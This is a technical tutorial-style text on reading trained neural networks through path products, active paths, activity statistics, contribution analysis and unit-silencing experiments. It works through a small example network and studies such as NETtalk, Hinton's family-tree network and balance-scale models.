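| Inputs on | h1 | h2 | y | Summed path products | The same with biases |
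|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| One | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 |

With biases included, the sums give the right value when one or both inputs are on, but they give 2 when both are off. No correction of this kind could get every case right, because a table of summed path products with a constant column is a linear formula, and no linear formula computes exclusive-or. The method must therefore fail in at least one case on any task that needs a hidden layer.

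Voss and colleagues found the same failure in InceptionV1. They often used "expanded weights", the product of neighbouring weight matrices with the non-linear steps left out or replaced by linear ones. These helped explain one unit that detects a black-and-white centre, by showing that its inputs together detect an absence of colour in the middle of the image patch. But they were misleading for boundary detectors, which respond where fine texture meets coarse texture, whichever side the fine texture is on. Fine texture on a given side excites the detector through some chains and inhibits it through others, so the sums come out near zero. This wrongly suggests that fine texture has no influence on a unit that depends on it heavily.

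### Counting only active paths

The repair is to leave out the chains that a stimulus does not use. Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020), in *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel*, treat a ReLU as a gate that is open when its sum is positive and closed otherwise. A path is active for a stimulus only if every gate along it is open. They prove that the output is then exactly

y = sum over all paths of (input value × path activity × path product)

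where path activity is 1 for an active path and 0 for any other. Their networks have no biases, but the constant input extends the formula to networks that do.

In the exclusive-or network, one input alone opens h1 but leaves h2 closed, because h2's sum is 0. The only active path from that input has a product of 1, so y is 1. With both inputs on, both gates are open. Each input then contributes 1 − 2 = −1, the bias of h2 contributes −1 × −2 = 2, and the total is 0. The summed path product of −1 was therefore correct only for turning on the second input when the first is already on, which lowers the output by 1. Turning on the first input raises the output by 1.

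A network with n hidden ReLU units has at most 2^n patterns of open and closed gates, and each pattern has its own table. For a small network one can go through them all. The example network uses only three of its four patterns:

- Only H1 is on whenever danger is present. The active chains give Escape = 4D.
- Only H2 is on for food alone. The active chains give Eat = 4F − 4R − 4D.
- Neither unit is on for risk, food with risk, or no input. No chain is active, and only Wait's bias is left.

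The missing pattern has both units on, which would require a stimulus to have both danger and food without danger. The full table W2 W1 describes the network only when both units are on, so it doesn't apply to any of the eight stimuli.

Active paths give the right outputs, but they don't explain why a unit stays off. Food with risk has no active paths, so a list of them omits the cancellation at H2 that makes the network wait. The reader has to go back to H2's incoming weights to find it. So it's worth keeping two lists for each stimulus, one of the active paths and one of the sums into the units that stayed off.

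Lakshminarayanan and Singh also tested how much of what a network learns lies in its pattern of gates. They used pairs of networks with the same architecture, in which one network opened and closed the gates of the other. They then froze the gate patterns and trained only the second network's weights, from a random start. The second network generalised as well as an ordinary ReLU network when the gate patterns came from late in training, but worse when they came from early in training. They conclude that almost all the information is in the gates, at least for the handwritten digits and small photographs they used. This information is still in the weights, because the gates depend on them, but a table that treats every gate as open leaves it out. Their networks were far larger than the ones psychologists use, and I would not assume the same proportion holds for a network with five hidden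 units.

Units with a smooth activation function have no gate that is simply open or closed. For these units, Ostojic and Fusi describe the equivalent step of rescaling the incoming weights by the unit's local gain, the slope of its activation function at the current sum. A tanh unit has a slope of 1 at a sum of 0 but only about 0.07 at a sum of 2. At a sum of 2, a chain through that unit with a path product of 4 therefore has an effect of about 0.28. This is the effect of a small change in the input. It can differ a lot from the unit's total contribution, which has to be calculated from its activity.

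A useful level between the single chain and the grand total is the sum over a group of units that switch on and off together. Ostojic and Fusi discuss networks that receive two stimulus values and a context signal, and must report one value in one context and the other value in the other. If the outgoing weights start large, training mostly changes those weights, and the incoming weights stay random. Every hidden unit then responds to a mixture of the two stimuli, and the units' responses to the stimuli show no groups, but the weights do. Among the units that are on in the first context, incoming weights from the first stimulus correlate with outgoing weights. The same holds for the second stimulus among the units that are on in the second context. Apart from scaling and the average weights, each correlation is the group's summed path product, so adding up the chains by group reveals the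 network's two pathways.

### Weight pathway analysis

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *How and what to learn*, turned summed path products into pictures. For an input i, a hidden unit j and an output k, their "penetration coefficient" is

c(i, j, k) = sum of the path products of all chains from i through j to k

With one hidden layer, only one such chain exists, and c is the incoming weight times the outgoing weight. Adding c over all hidden units gives the corresponding entry of W2 W1. When the inputs are the pixels of an image, the coefficients for one output also form an image, which Feng and colleagues call a radiograph. Red marks pixels that raise the output, and blue marks pixels that lower it.

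The argument given for the method is that activation functions such as tanh never decrease, so the sign of a path product gives the direction in which an input moves the output. This holds for a single path but not for a sum over several paths, because the units may have different slopes at the moment in question. The sign of the sum can then be wrong, as the exclusive-or example shows.

The first tests used images of 100 by 100 pixels, each with a circle on a background of −1. The circle had a brightness of 1, 2 or 3, and the network had to tell the three images apart. It had 200 tanh hidden units, three outputs and no biases. Instead of using backpropagation, training changed one randomly chosen weight at a time and kept the change if it reduced the error.

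The radiographs were easy to read when the circles were in different places. The output for the first image had positive coefficients inside the first circle and negative ones everywhere else, and the other two circles were visible as separate patches. A linear network learned much the same pattern.

When all three circles lay in the same place, only brightness distinguished the images, and a linear network could not pick out the middle one. The tanh network could, by pairing hidden units with opposite weights. Two units with made-up weights show how this works for a circle of brightness e:

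y = tanh(4e − 6) + tanh(10 − 4e)

For brightness 1, 2 and 3, y is 0.04, 1.93 and 0.04. At either extreme one unit is near +1 and the other near −1, so they cancel, while at the middle brightness both are near +1. The path products from e are 4 and −4, and their sum is 0. (The constants −6 and 10 stand in for the background pixels, which have the same value in every image and so can do the work of a bias.)

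In the trained network, the coefficients of these paired units likewise almost cancelled. The radiograph for the middle image therefore left out the units that solved the problem and mostly showed a different set, which lowered the output for all three images. Feng and colleagues found the missing units by sorting the hidden units into types and making a separate radiograph for each.

Feng and colleagues then trained networks with 784 inputs and 600 hidden units on three, five or ten handwritten digits, using one image of each. With three digits, all three shapes were clearly visible in every radiograph. With ten, each output's own digit still stood out, but the others had merged into one negative region. Raising the target values for the outputs made the network rely more on cooperating units. The radiographs hardly changed, so to detect the difference they had to count which hidden units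 contributed most to each output. In a further test with 600 training images, a tanh network was about 8 per cent more accurate on new digits than a linear one, but there was again no obvious difference between their radiographs.

Feng and colleagues conclude that networks store information "holographically", meaning that every subnetwork encodes all the training samples. The radiographs support the weaker claim that, with a handful of images, each output's coefficients carry traces of all of them. This probably has more to do with the training targets than with hidden layers. Each output has to be high for its own image and low for all the others, so its weights must reflect the others too. A network with no hidden layer, trained by gradient descent from weights of zero, would show the same overlapping shapes, because its weights end up as a weighted sum of its training images. For ten digits,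 the claim is already an extrapolation from three and five, and with 600 images the radiographs show what the examples of a digit have in common, not the individual examples.

### Two networks from 1986

People read networks from their weights long before these methods had names. One example is the symmetry detector that Rumelhart and colleagues trained, whose summed path products are all close to zero. The weights from the six input positions to one hidden unit are 14.2, −3.6, 7.2, −7.2, 3.6 and −14.2. The other hidden unit has nearly the same weights with the signs reversed, and both inhibit the output with a weight of −8.8. The first position has a path product of about −125 through one hidden unit and +125 through the other. The two products nearly cancel at every position, leaving no sum larger than 0.9.

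The weights are clear when each hidden unit is read separately. Divided by 3.6, the weights from the left half of the string are roughly 4, −1 and 2. The eight possible left halves therefore give eight different sums, the whole numbers from −1 to 6, and only a mirror-image right half can cancel each one. If the weights were equal in size, the asymmetrical string 100100 would also cancel. When a string doesn't cancel, one hidden unit gets a positive sum and the other a negative sum, and the unit with the positive sum comes on and switches the output off. This is why the network needs both units, and why adding up their chains hides what they do.

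In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) read the weights of a larger network. The network learned facts about two families, one English and one Italian, with twelve people each and family trees of the same shape. Given a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "has aunt", it had to turn on the output units for the right people. The 24 input units for people fed six hidden units, and the 12 input units for relationships fed another six. Two more hidden layers, of twelve and six units, led to the 24 output units.

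Each person at the input connects to each person at the output through 6 × 12 × 6 = 432 chains. Hinton drew the weights from the people to their six hidden units instead of following these chains, and placed each English person above the Italian in the same position in the family tree. Only one person's input unit is on at a time, so the weight from that person to a hidden unit is the person's whole contribution to the unit's sum. The reader can therefore look for what the people with large weights to a unit have in common.

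One unit mainly separated the English from the Italians, while most of the others ignored nationality and gave matching English and Italian people nearly the same weights. Another unit encoded generation, with the middle generation at an intermediate level, and a third encoded the branch of the family. The input did not mark any of these features. None of the six units encoded the person's sex, which surprised Hinton at first. This is probably because the relationship alone determines the sex of the answer (an aunt is always a woman), so the sex of the person asked about adds no information. One of the six relationship units did encode the sex of the answer.

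The reading also helps to explain how the network generalised. Hinton trained it on 100 of the 104 facts and tested it on the other four. It got all four right in one run and three in the other. Direct associations between input and output people would have failed, because the person asked about in each test had appeared in training only with other answers, which made the correlation with the right answer negative. Features such as generation and branch can still lead to the right answer. However, four test facts are very few, and the labels cover only the first layer, so they don't show how the middle layers combined the features.

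Hinton made the weights easier to read by shrinking every weight by 0.2 per cent after each change. Weights that did little to reduce the error faded, and after 1,500 sweeps the size of a weight indicated its usefulness. Without this decay, 573 sweeps had been enough to learn the facts. As a side effect, decay sometimes splits one job between two similar units, because it penalises the sum of the squared weights, and two weights of w/2 have a smaller sum of squares than a single weight of w.

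### Paths that go round a loop

In a recurrent network, hidden units also send activity to one another, which arrives one time step later. Rumelhart and colleagues pointed out that such a network is equivalent to a layered one with a layer for every time step and the same weights between successive layers. Paths from stimulus to response can therefore differ in length. Suppose a hidden unit has an incoming weight of 1, a connection to itself of 0.5 and an outgoing weight of 2. If it passes its sum on unchanged, a stimulus of 1 adds 2 to the output at once, 1 a step later and 0.5 the step after that.

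Sharma, Goodman and Akarca (2026), in *Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation in Neural Networks*, add up path products over such routes. They put all the weights of a network into one square matrix W, with a row and a column for every unit. The entries of W², W³ and so on are the summed path products of all routes with two connections (or "hops"), three, and so on. Their combined measure is

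R = sum of (αW / λ)^k for k from 2 to L + 1

where L is the number of time steps, λ is the largest eigenvalue of W, which measures how strongly activity can grow from one hop to the next, and α is a discount of 0.8 that makes longer routes count for less. The part of R that links inputs to outputs plays the same role as W2 W1 in a network without loops.

Sharma and colleagues trained ten networks on each of four tasks. Each task had 16 noisy inputs in four groups and five time steps. Depending on the task, the networks had to output each group's average, or the differences, running sums or products of those averages. They worked out the ideal input-output table for each task and compared it with R and with the raw weights between hidden units.

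| Task | Correlation of R with the ideal table | Correlation of the raw recurrent weights |
|---|---|---|
| Averages | 0.99 | 0.24 |
| Differences | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| Running sums | 0.94 | 0.10 |
| Products | 0.92 | 0.03 |

The multi-hop measure clearly recovers what these networks do, but it was compared with a weak baseline, the raw recurrent weights. Those weights connect hidden units to hidden units, whose order is arbitrary, so there was little reason to expect them to resemble a table of inputs and outputs. The product of the input and output weights, without the recurrent loop, would have been a stronger baseline. The result for products is also weaker than it seems. The ideal table in that case contains the average sensitivity of each output to each input, which is zero for every true product. Only the first output, which reports the first group's average, has nonzero entries. R recovered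 that one linear part and could not have shown the multiplication.

The number of hops in a route shows how long ago a stimulus arrived, so separating routes by length gives information that a single table cannot. Sharma and colleagues trained networks on a signal that alternated with noise, so that the useful inputs came at the last time step and at two and four steps before it. The expected grouping of inputs and outputs appeared in routes of two, four and six hops, but largely disappeared in routes of three and five hops, which carry the noise.

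A weak trace of the grouping remained even there. Every route of more than two hops passes through the same recurrent weights, so changing the routes for one delay also affects the routes for the others. As with H2's chain from risk to Eat, a route in the weights is a path that activity could take, but it may not carry anything useful when a stimulus arrives.

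## Recording hidden units and combining activity with weights

To find out which routes carry something, one has to run the network. The procedure is to present every stimulus, write down the activity of each hidden unit, and look for order in the resulting table. For the example network, the table has eight rows:

| Stimulus | H1 | H2 | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | Wait |
| Risk | 0 | 0 | Wait |
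| Food with risk | 0 | 0 | Wait |
| Food | 0 | 2 | Eat |
| Danger | 2 | 0 | Escape |
| Danger with risk | 2 | 0 | Escape |
| Danger with food | 2 | 0 | Escape |
| All three | 2 | 0 | Escape |

Each response has its own pattern of hidden activity, so sorting the stimuli by activity also sorts them by response. With hundreds of hidden units, nobody can do this by eye, so people use statistics. The usual methods fail mostly because they use only the activities and leave out the weights to the output units.

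### Clusters

Cluster analysis treats each row of the table as a point in a space with one dimension per hidden unit. The hierarchical version joins the two closest points into a group, then keeps joining the next closest points or groups until all the points belong to a single tree.

In the 1980s, Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg recorded the hidden units of NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce English text. NETtalk received a window of seven letters and gave the sound of the middle one. It had 203 input units, 80 hidden units, 26 output units and 18,629 weights and thresholds. After training on 1,000 common words, it got 95 per cent of the sounds right. About a fifth of the hidden units were highly active for any one input. One unit responded only to vowels, but most were involved in several regularities between letters and sounds.

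Sejnowski and Rosenberg averaged the hidden activity for each of 79 letter-to-sound correspondences and clustered the averages. Vowels separated completely from consonants. Within the vowels, correspondences grouped mainly by letter, and within the consonants by similarity of sound. Two more networks, trained from different random weights, ended with completely different weights but nearly the same clustering tree. Clustering has an advantage over reading weights here because the distances between stimuli do not depend on which hidden unit performs which function.

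In *Analyzing the Internal Representations of Trained Neural Networks*, Bullinaria found that averages can hide what happens to single words. The network is a descendant of NETtalk with a window of 13 letters, 300 hidden units and two sets of 38 output units. It learned all 2,998 of its one-syllable words and pronounced 98.8 per cent of 166 made-up words correctly. About 30 hidden units would have been enough, but Bullinaria used more so that the network would fail gradually when damaged.

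The averages again gave a sensible tree. Bullinaria then clustered 72 single words containing the letter *i*, which is short in "tint" and long in "pine". The tree put "give" with "gibe" and "pint" with "tint", although the network pronounced all four correctly. It also put words ending in *-ind*, such as "find" and "mind", among the short vowels. Someone who saw only the tree would conclude that the network had learned that a final *e* lengthens the vowel but had not learned the exceptions. The points were all about equally far apart (a mean distance of 3.8, with a standard deviation of 0.8), so small differences determined the shape of the tree. The tree for a version with 30 hidden units also misplaced the exceptions.

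### Components and discriminants

Principal component analysis finds the direction in which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. People usually plot the first two or three components and ignore the rest.

If each of the eight stimuli occurs once, H1 has a variance of 1 and H2 has a variance of 0.44. The first component accounts for 76 per cent of the total variance and is mostly H1, because four of the eight stimuli turn H1 on and only one turns H2 on. If food came alone on half the trials and danger on one trial in eight, H2 would have the larger variance, with no change to the network. The components therefore depend on the mixture of stimuli as well as on the weights.

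In the reading-aloud network, the first two components separated vowels, consonants and silent letters. But the first three accounted for only 24 per cent of the variance (38 per cent with 30 hidden units), and many exception words were again misplaced. Bullinaria did somewhat better with multi-dimensional scaling, which arranges the points on a flat map so that the order of the distances between them stays as close as possible to the original. For the average activities, distances on the map had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the original distances, compared with 0.56 for the first two components. On maps with many words, however, words that belonged together often ended up apart.

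Discriminant analysis takes groups that the analyst supplies, here words with a long *i* and words with a short one, and finds the direction that best separates them. Its score is the share of the variance along that direction that lies between the groups. For 160 words, the score was 1.0000, both for these groups and when Bullinaria assigned the words to two groups at random. This happened because with more hidden units than words, some direction will separate almost any two groups.

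Using all 511 relevant training words gave a score of 0.98 for the real groups and 0.61 for random ones. But the direction failed on new words that the network pronounced correctly. With 14,766 words and made-up words, the score fell to 0.83 and the groups overlapped heavily. In *Internal Representations of a Connectionist Model of Reading Aloud*, Bullinaria (1994) then adjusted the direction step by step until it classified every word correctly, but the borderline words were still not the ones for which the network's outputs were ambiguous. The same procedure could even separate random groups of training words, though not with 30 hidden units.

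A control with random groups is easy to run and should accompany any classifier trained on hidden activity. A classifier that passes this control shows only that the information is present in the hidden layer, because the output units may use a different direction from the one the classifier found.

### Bands of activity

One can also read the table a column at a time. *Observing Hidden Unit Activations* describes a plot with one dot for each stimulus, positioned by the unit's activity and shifted slightly at random to keep the dots from overlapping. In 1995 Istvan Berkeley, Michael Dawson and colleagues reported that these dots often fall into separate bands, and that the stimuli within a band tend to have something in common.

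H1 has two bands, one at 2 for the stimuli that include danger and one at 0 for those that don't. H2's band at 2 contains one stimulus, food alone. The other seven stimuli are all at 0, although their summed inputs to H2 range from −4 to 0, and they have nothing in common except that none of them activates H2. A band at zero is often a mixture of unrelated stimuli like this.

Dawson's group worked mainly with "value units", whose activation function is a bell curve, so a unit is active only when its summed input is close to a particular value. Dawson and Zimmerman (2003), in *Interpreting the Internal Structure of a Connectionist Model of the Balance Scale Task*, used them for a problem that psychologists give to children. A scale has five pegs on each side, with one to five weights on one peg per side, and the child must say which side will go down. The correct rule compares the torque (weight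 times distance) on the two sides. The network had 20 input units, four hidden units and two output units, and after 4,120 training sweeps it solved all 625 possible problems.

A hidden unit cannot multiply its inputs, so Dawson and Zimmerman looked for a rule that only adds. They compared each unit's sum with

(right weight + right distance) − (left weight + left distance)

and found correlations of 0.97 in size for three units and 0.92 for the fourth. The correlations with the difference in torque were lower, at 0.92 and 0.87. Each unit was active over its own range of the additive rule. One responded when the left side was much heavier and another when the right side was, while problems near balance produced overlapping activity in all four. A cluster analysis of the four activities sorted the problems into seven groups, three for each side and one for balance.

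The additive rule correctly answers 573 of the 625 problems in the training set, not all of them as Dawson and Zimmerman write. It fails, for example, when one side has five weights at distance 1 and the other has two weights at distance 3. The first side has the larger sum (6 against 5), but the second has the larger torque (6 against 5). The network answers all 625 problems correctly, so its hidden units must carry something more exact than the additive rule.

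A likely candidate is a sum of logarithms. Each possible weight and distance has its own pattern of input units, so a hidden unit can learn to add any amount for each value. If these amounts are logarithms, their sum is the logarithm of the torque, and comparing the two sides always gives the right answer. Over the 625 problems, the difference in log torque correlates at 0.97 with the additive rule and at 0.92 with the difference in torque, the same figures reported for three of the four hidden units. Units that followed the additive rule would give 1 and 0.95. Matching correlations don't prove that the units add logarithms, and confirming this would require looking at the incoming weights. But the 0.97 correlation was clearly not enough to establish the additive rule, and checking that rule against the responses would have ruled it out.

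Berkeley took units with easily described bands as a sign that networks differ less from symbol systems than people suppose. *Coarse Coding in Value Unit Networks* argues that this conclusion is premature. In the balance-scale network, for example, no single unit's band determines the response to problems near balance.

### Large variance and small influence

Clustering and component analysis both give more importance to units whose activity varies more. But the size of a ReLU unit's activity is partly arbitrary, because doubling its incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones doesn't change the network's outputs. Doing this to H1 raises its share of the hidden layer's variance from 70 to 90 per cent. A unit with strongly varying activity and an outgoing weight near zero would also dominate the first component, but barely affect the network's outputs.

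The opposite case, in which a response depends on a small signal, occurs in trained networks. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks with 32 binary inputs to give two answers at once. The easy answer was the value of one input, and the hard answer was whether an odd number of four other inputs were active. The networks learned to give both answers perfectly, including for stimuli that were not used in training.

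In the last hidden layer, the easy answer explained over half of the variance and the hard one only about 5 per cent. A plot of the first two components showed two clean clusters, one for each value of the easy answer, and almost no trace of the hard one. Someone who saw only this plot would think the network only copied one input.

The easy answer explains more of the variance than the hard one partly because the network learns it first. Its share also kept growing long after the network had mastered it, especially while the hard answer was improving. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard answer first, the gap narrowed but did not close. The gap also arises because a network can break a hard problem into intermediate steps in several ways, so the relevant activity may follow those steps instead of the final answer. To allow for this, the researchers measured the variance explained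 by every pattern of the four relevant inputs. This change alone did not close the gap, but combining it with training the hard answer first did.

The bias also affects comparisons between networks. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses representational similarity analysis, which compares which pairs of stimuli two systems represent as similar. By this measure, networks trained on both answers looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one. Networks trained only on the hard answer did not look particularly similar even to one another, although they had all learned the same task. Looking at single units does not avoid the problem, since most units that carried information about the hard answer varied more with the easy one.

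### Contributions

An output unit can rely on a small signal if it gives that signal large weights, so finding out what the unit relies on requires combining the recorded activity with the output weights.

Bullinaria did this by treating the weights into each output unit as a direction in the space of hidden activity. A word's position along this direction, plus the bias, is the output unit's total input. The long and short *i* words separated without overlap along these directions. The best direction from discriminant analysis was 113 degrees away from the one the network used, and the adjusted direction was still 63 degrees away. In the network with 30 hidden units, the angles were 24 and 3 degrees, so the statistical methods are more trustworthy when there are few spare units.

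The words closest to the border were mostly exception words such as "pint", regular words with irregular neighbours such as "hive", and words with two pronunciations such as "wind". When Bullinaria shrank all the weights to imitate brain damage, these words were among the first to cross the border. The network then tended to give exception words a regular pronunciation, which is also the typical error in surface dyslexia, a reading disorder that can follow brain damage.

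To see which hidden units produced an output unit's sum, we multiply each hidden unit's activity by its weight to the output, which gives its contribution. In the example network, H2 contributes 2 × 2 = 4 to Eat when only food is present. When only risk is present, it contributes 0 × 2 = 0, whereas the summed path products gave −4. Contributions, like path products, stay the same under the rescaling that changed H1's variance. They don't show why a unit is off, and neither do active paths, so the reader still has to check that unit's summed input.

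D. Sanger introduced contribution analysis in 1989 and applied it to a small version of NETtalk. Sanger multiplied the product of activity and weight by the sign of the target, so that a positive number always means a push towards the correct answer. In the exclusive-or network with two ReLU units, h2 contributes −2 to the output when both inputs are on. The output should then be off, which makes the target's sign negative, so Sanger's version is +2.

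Contributions also suggest which responses depend on a single unit. If one contribution is larger than the output's sum, removing it should reverse the sum's sign, which one can test by silencing the unit. In a simple model that Bullinaria and Nick Chater studied, every stimulus depended on at least one such contribution when the network had the minimum number of hidden units, but no stimulus did when it had more than about 150.

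### Connections that skip a layer

Some networks have direct connections from input to output as well as a hidden layer, so a record of hidden unit activity misses the direct influence of the inputs. In *Analyzing Cross Connected Networks*, Shultz and Elman extended contribution analysis to these networks. They made a table of contributions with a row for each stimulus and a column for each connection to an output unit, whether from an input or a hidden unit, and ran a principal component analysis on it.

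Their networks grew by *cascade-correlation*, a training method that starts with no hidden units and adds them one at a time. Each new unit receives connections from all the inputs and all earlier hidden units, so every hidden unit forms its own layer. The hardest test was telling apart two interlocking spirals, each with 97 points and three turns around the centre. For every point (x, y) on one spiral, the point (−x, −y) lies on the other.

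The first analysis showed this symmetry but could not separate the spirals, apparently because Sanger's third factor multiplies each contribution by the sign of the target. Opposite points had contributions of opposite sign and targets of opposite sign, so the multiplication made them look the same. Shultz and Oshima-Takane (1994), in *Analysis of unscaled contributions in cross connected networks*, dropped the factor. A network does not use its targets when it computes a response, so there is little reason to include them in an explanation of that computation.

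The spirals still did not separate, because the analysis used correlations. Shultz, Oshima-Takane and Takane argue for covariances instead in *Analysis of Unstandardized Contributions in Cross Connected Networks*. A correlation divides each column of the table by its standard deviation. A contribution is a fixed weight times a varying activity, so its standard deviation is the size of the weight times the standard deviation of the activity. Dividing by it removes everything about the weight except its sign. Two connections with weights of 10 and 0.1 then count equally, and the analysis again compares activities.

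With covariances, the second and fourth components together placed all but 22 of the 194 points on the correct spiral. Covariances also improved the results on a version of exclusive-or with 100 pairs of graded inputs. The largest component, with 44.3 per cent of the variance, separated "on" from "off", whereas the third component had done so when the researchers used correlations. But in the spiral network, the largest component, with 40.7 per cent of the variance, still followed the x coordinate, and the two that separated the spirals had only 30.5 per cent between them. Including the weights makes the components more relevant to the output but does not guarantee that the largest one shows the response.

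### Two pathways for the past tense

A network with both direct and hidden connections has two pathways by design, and contributions can measure what each pathway comes to carry. Gert Westermann and Nicolas Ruh built a network of this kind that turns the sounds of an English verb into the sounds of its past tense. It starts with direct connections and a minimal hidden layer. When learning stalls, it adds three hidden units near the existing hidden unit with the most accumulated error. Each hidden unit responds to a group of similar-sounding verbs, and only the most active one sends anything to the outputs.

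Westermann and Jones (2021), in *Origins of Dissociations in the English Past Tense*, trained five such networks on 1,271 verbs, of which 111 were irregular. The networks grew to about 361 hidden units and learned every verb. For each verb, Westermann and Jones measured the flow through the two pathways as

direct flow = sum over all inputs i and outputs o of |w(o, i) × a(i)|

hidden flow = sum over all outputs o of |w(o, h) × a(h)|

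where h is the one active hidden unit. These are contributions with their signs removed. In the network that they report in detail, the averages were:

| Verbs | Direct flow | Hidden flow |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | 864.3 | 21.4 |
| Irregular | 844.1 | 75.5 |

The direct pathway was slightly more active for regular verbs, and the hidden pathway was more than three times as active for irregular ones. The networks were given no labels marking which verbs were regular. Some researchers have taken similar differences in brain scans as evidence that people use a rule for regular verbs and a separate memory for irregular ones. Here both pathways learned by the same procedure, so such a difference does not require two mechanisms.

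The best predictor of hidden flow was how often a verb occurs in the past tense, followed by how many similar-sounding verbs form the past tense differently. Frequent verbs use hidden units more because the network adds these units where errors accumulate, and the many small errors on frequent verbs add up. Frequent regular verbs such as "ask" and "look" used the hidden pathway relatively heavily, while the irregular verbs "sweep" and "kneel" used mostly the direct one, so it would also be wrong to label the pathways "regular" and "irregular".

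The small difference in direct flow arises because verbs with more sounds turn on more input units, which increases the flow whatever the weights are. When Westermann and Jones divided the direct flow by the number of active inputs, the order reversed, with 30.6 for regular verbs and 36.0 for irregular ones.

Removing the signs may also make the direct pathway look more dominant than it is. Two contributions of +5 and −5 to the same output count as a flow of 10, though their joint effect is 0. Much of the flow in the direct pathway may cancel like this because many inputs are active at once, whereas the hidden pathway has only one active unit at a time and so no cancellation. The unsigned measure suits the comparison with brain scans because their signal is thought to reflect the total input to a region. Signed contributions are better for interpreting the network because they add up to what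 each output unit receives.

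## Silencing units and changing weights to test a reading

A reading is a causal claim. Saying that H1 carries danger to escape means that the network would stop escaping from danger if H1 stopped working. Path products and contributions can suggest such a claim, but they describe only the unaltered network. Testing the claim requires changing the network and running the stimuli again. One can *silence* a unit, by holding its activity at zero whatever its input, or edit a weight. Before making either change, one should use the reading to predict which responses will change and which will stay the same.

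### Predictions for the example network

Silencing H1 makes Escape 0 for every stimulus. The network then waits in response to all four stimuli that include danger, and its other four responses stay the same. Silencing H2 makes the network wait when the stimulus is food alone and changes no other response. So escape depends on H1 and eating depends on H2, which matches the reading of the weights.

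A good reading also predicts which response replaces the one lost by silencing a unit. With H1 silenced, nothing drives escape, but the network waits instead of eating when danger and food are both present, because danger still inhibits H2. This inhibition is easy to overlook because in the intact network it only breaks a tie between Escape and Eat. If the weight from danger to H2 is also set to 0, the network eats despite the danger.

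Silencing H2 cannot show why the network refuses food when there is risk, because H2 is already at 0. According to the reading, the weight from risk to H2 keeps it there, and setting that weight to 0 tests this. The table shows the results of this edit and two others.

| Change | Stimuli with a new response | Old response | New response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence H1 | All four with danger | Escape | Wait |
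| Silence H2 | Food | Eat | Wait |
| Weight from risk to H2: −2 to 0 | Food with risk | Wait | Eat |
| Weight from food to H2: 2 to 3 | Food with risk | Wait | Eat |
| Bias of H2: 0 to 1 | Food with risk; no stimulus | Wait | Eat |

Removing H2's weight from risk changes the one response that the reading predicts it should change. Raising H2's weight from food to 3 has the same effect, because the network's caution depends on the balance between these two weights. A successful edit therefore does not prove that the caution is located in one weight.

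Raising H2's bias also makes the network eat despite risk, but then it tries to eat when there is no stimulus. No value of the bias avoids this, because food with risk and no stimulus both give H2 a sum of 0, and the bias raises both sums by the same amount.

Engineers who repair faulty networks also risk changing responses they meant to keep. *Local Repair of Neural Networks Using Optimization* (2021) gives an example with two hidden units in which changing one weight from 0.01 to 0.02 corrects a misclassified input, and warns that such a small change can disturb the network's other outputs. *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021) explains that restricting a repair to a few weights limits which parts of the network change, but not how its responses change. If a network has eight possible stimuli, an experimenter can catch unintended changes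 by checking all eight after every edit.

### Zero is not always neutral

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value for a silenced component. One can instead hold the component at its average activity, or give it the activity it has for a different stimulus. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes setting it to the constant that reduces the network's performance least.

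Whether a unit is set to zero or held at its average activity can reverse the result of a test. H1's average over the eight stimuli is 1. Holding it there makes Escape 2 for every stimulus, so the network escapes from everything except food alone. This abolishes waiting and leaves escape intact, whereas setting H1 to zero abolishes escape and leaves waiting intact. Using the average also causes fewer wrong responses, three instead of four. If danger were present on fewer than a quarter of the trials, H1's average would be below 0.5, and holding it there would abolish escape too.

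Zero is a sensible replacement value for a ReLU unit because it is the unit's value when off. For a tanh unit, zero is halfway between the two extremes, so silencing the unit removes its influence in both directions. When the choice is unclear, the test can be repeated with other values. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) used zero, the average, and the activity for a contrasting input, and found the same division of labour between groups of units with all three. The contrasting input impaired the model most, since it pushes the model towards the wrong answer.

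### Units that cover for each other

Silencing units one at a time can miss units that do the same job. Suppose we replace H1 with two copies, H1a and H1b. Both have H1's incoming weights, but each has a weight of 1 to Escape instead of 2. When danger is present, together they still add 4 to Escape, so all eight responses stay the same.

Silencing H1a leaves Escape at 2, which is still above Wait's 1, so the network escapes. Silencing H1b has the same result. Escape falls to 0 and the network waits only when both are silent. Someone who silenced one unit at a time would conclude that no hidden unit matters for escape.

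Besides testing whether a unit or group is necessary, it helps to test whether it is sufficient by silencing everything else. H1a is not necessary for escape, but it is sufficient, because the network still escapes when H1b and H2 are both silent.

Trained networks contain similar backups. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) found six units in a language model that, after the word "an", favour words beginning with a vowel. They silenced nearly all the other units of this type in the same six layers, then tried all 64 combinations of the six. They measured the effect using KL divergence, which is 0 when the predicted probabilities match the intact model's and grows as they differ more.

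| Units silenced, out of the six | Average divergence |
|---|---|
| None | 0.06 |
| Any one | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| The strongest and one particular partner | 0.65 |
| Those two and a third | 2.20 |
| All except the strongest | 0.68 |
| All six | 4.56 |

The strongest unit recovers most of the effect when the other five are silenced, but silencing it alone makes little difference. Some groups have less redundancy. In a group that copies names from earlier in the text, silencing a single unit raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

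### Scores from many combinations

A person can test all eight combinations of silenced units in a network with three hidden units. Ten units have 1,024 combinations, so a single score for each unit is a useful summary. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, use the *Shapley value*, a measure from game theory for dividing a group's earnings fairly among its members. To calculate it, we silence the units one by one and record how much performance drops at each step. A unit's score is the average drop when it is silenced, taken over all possible orders.

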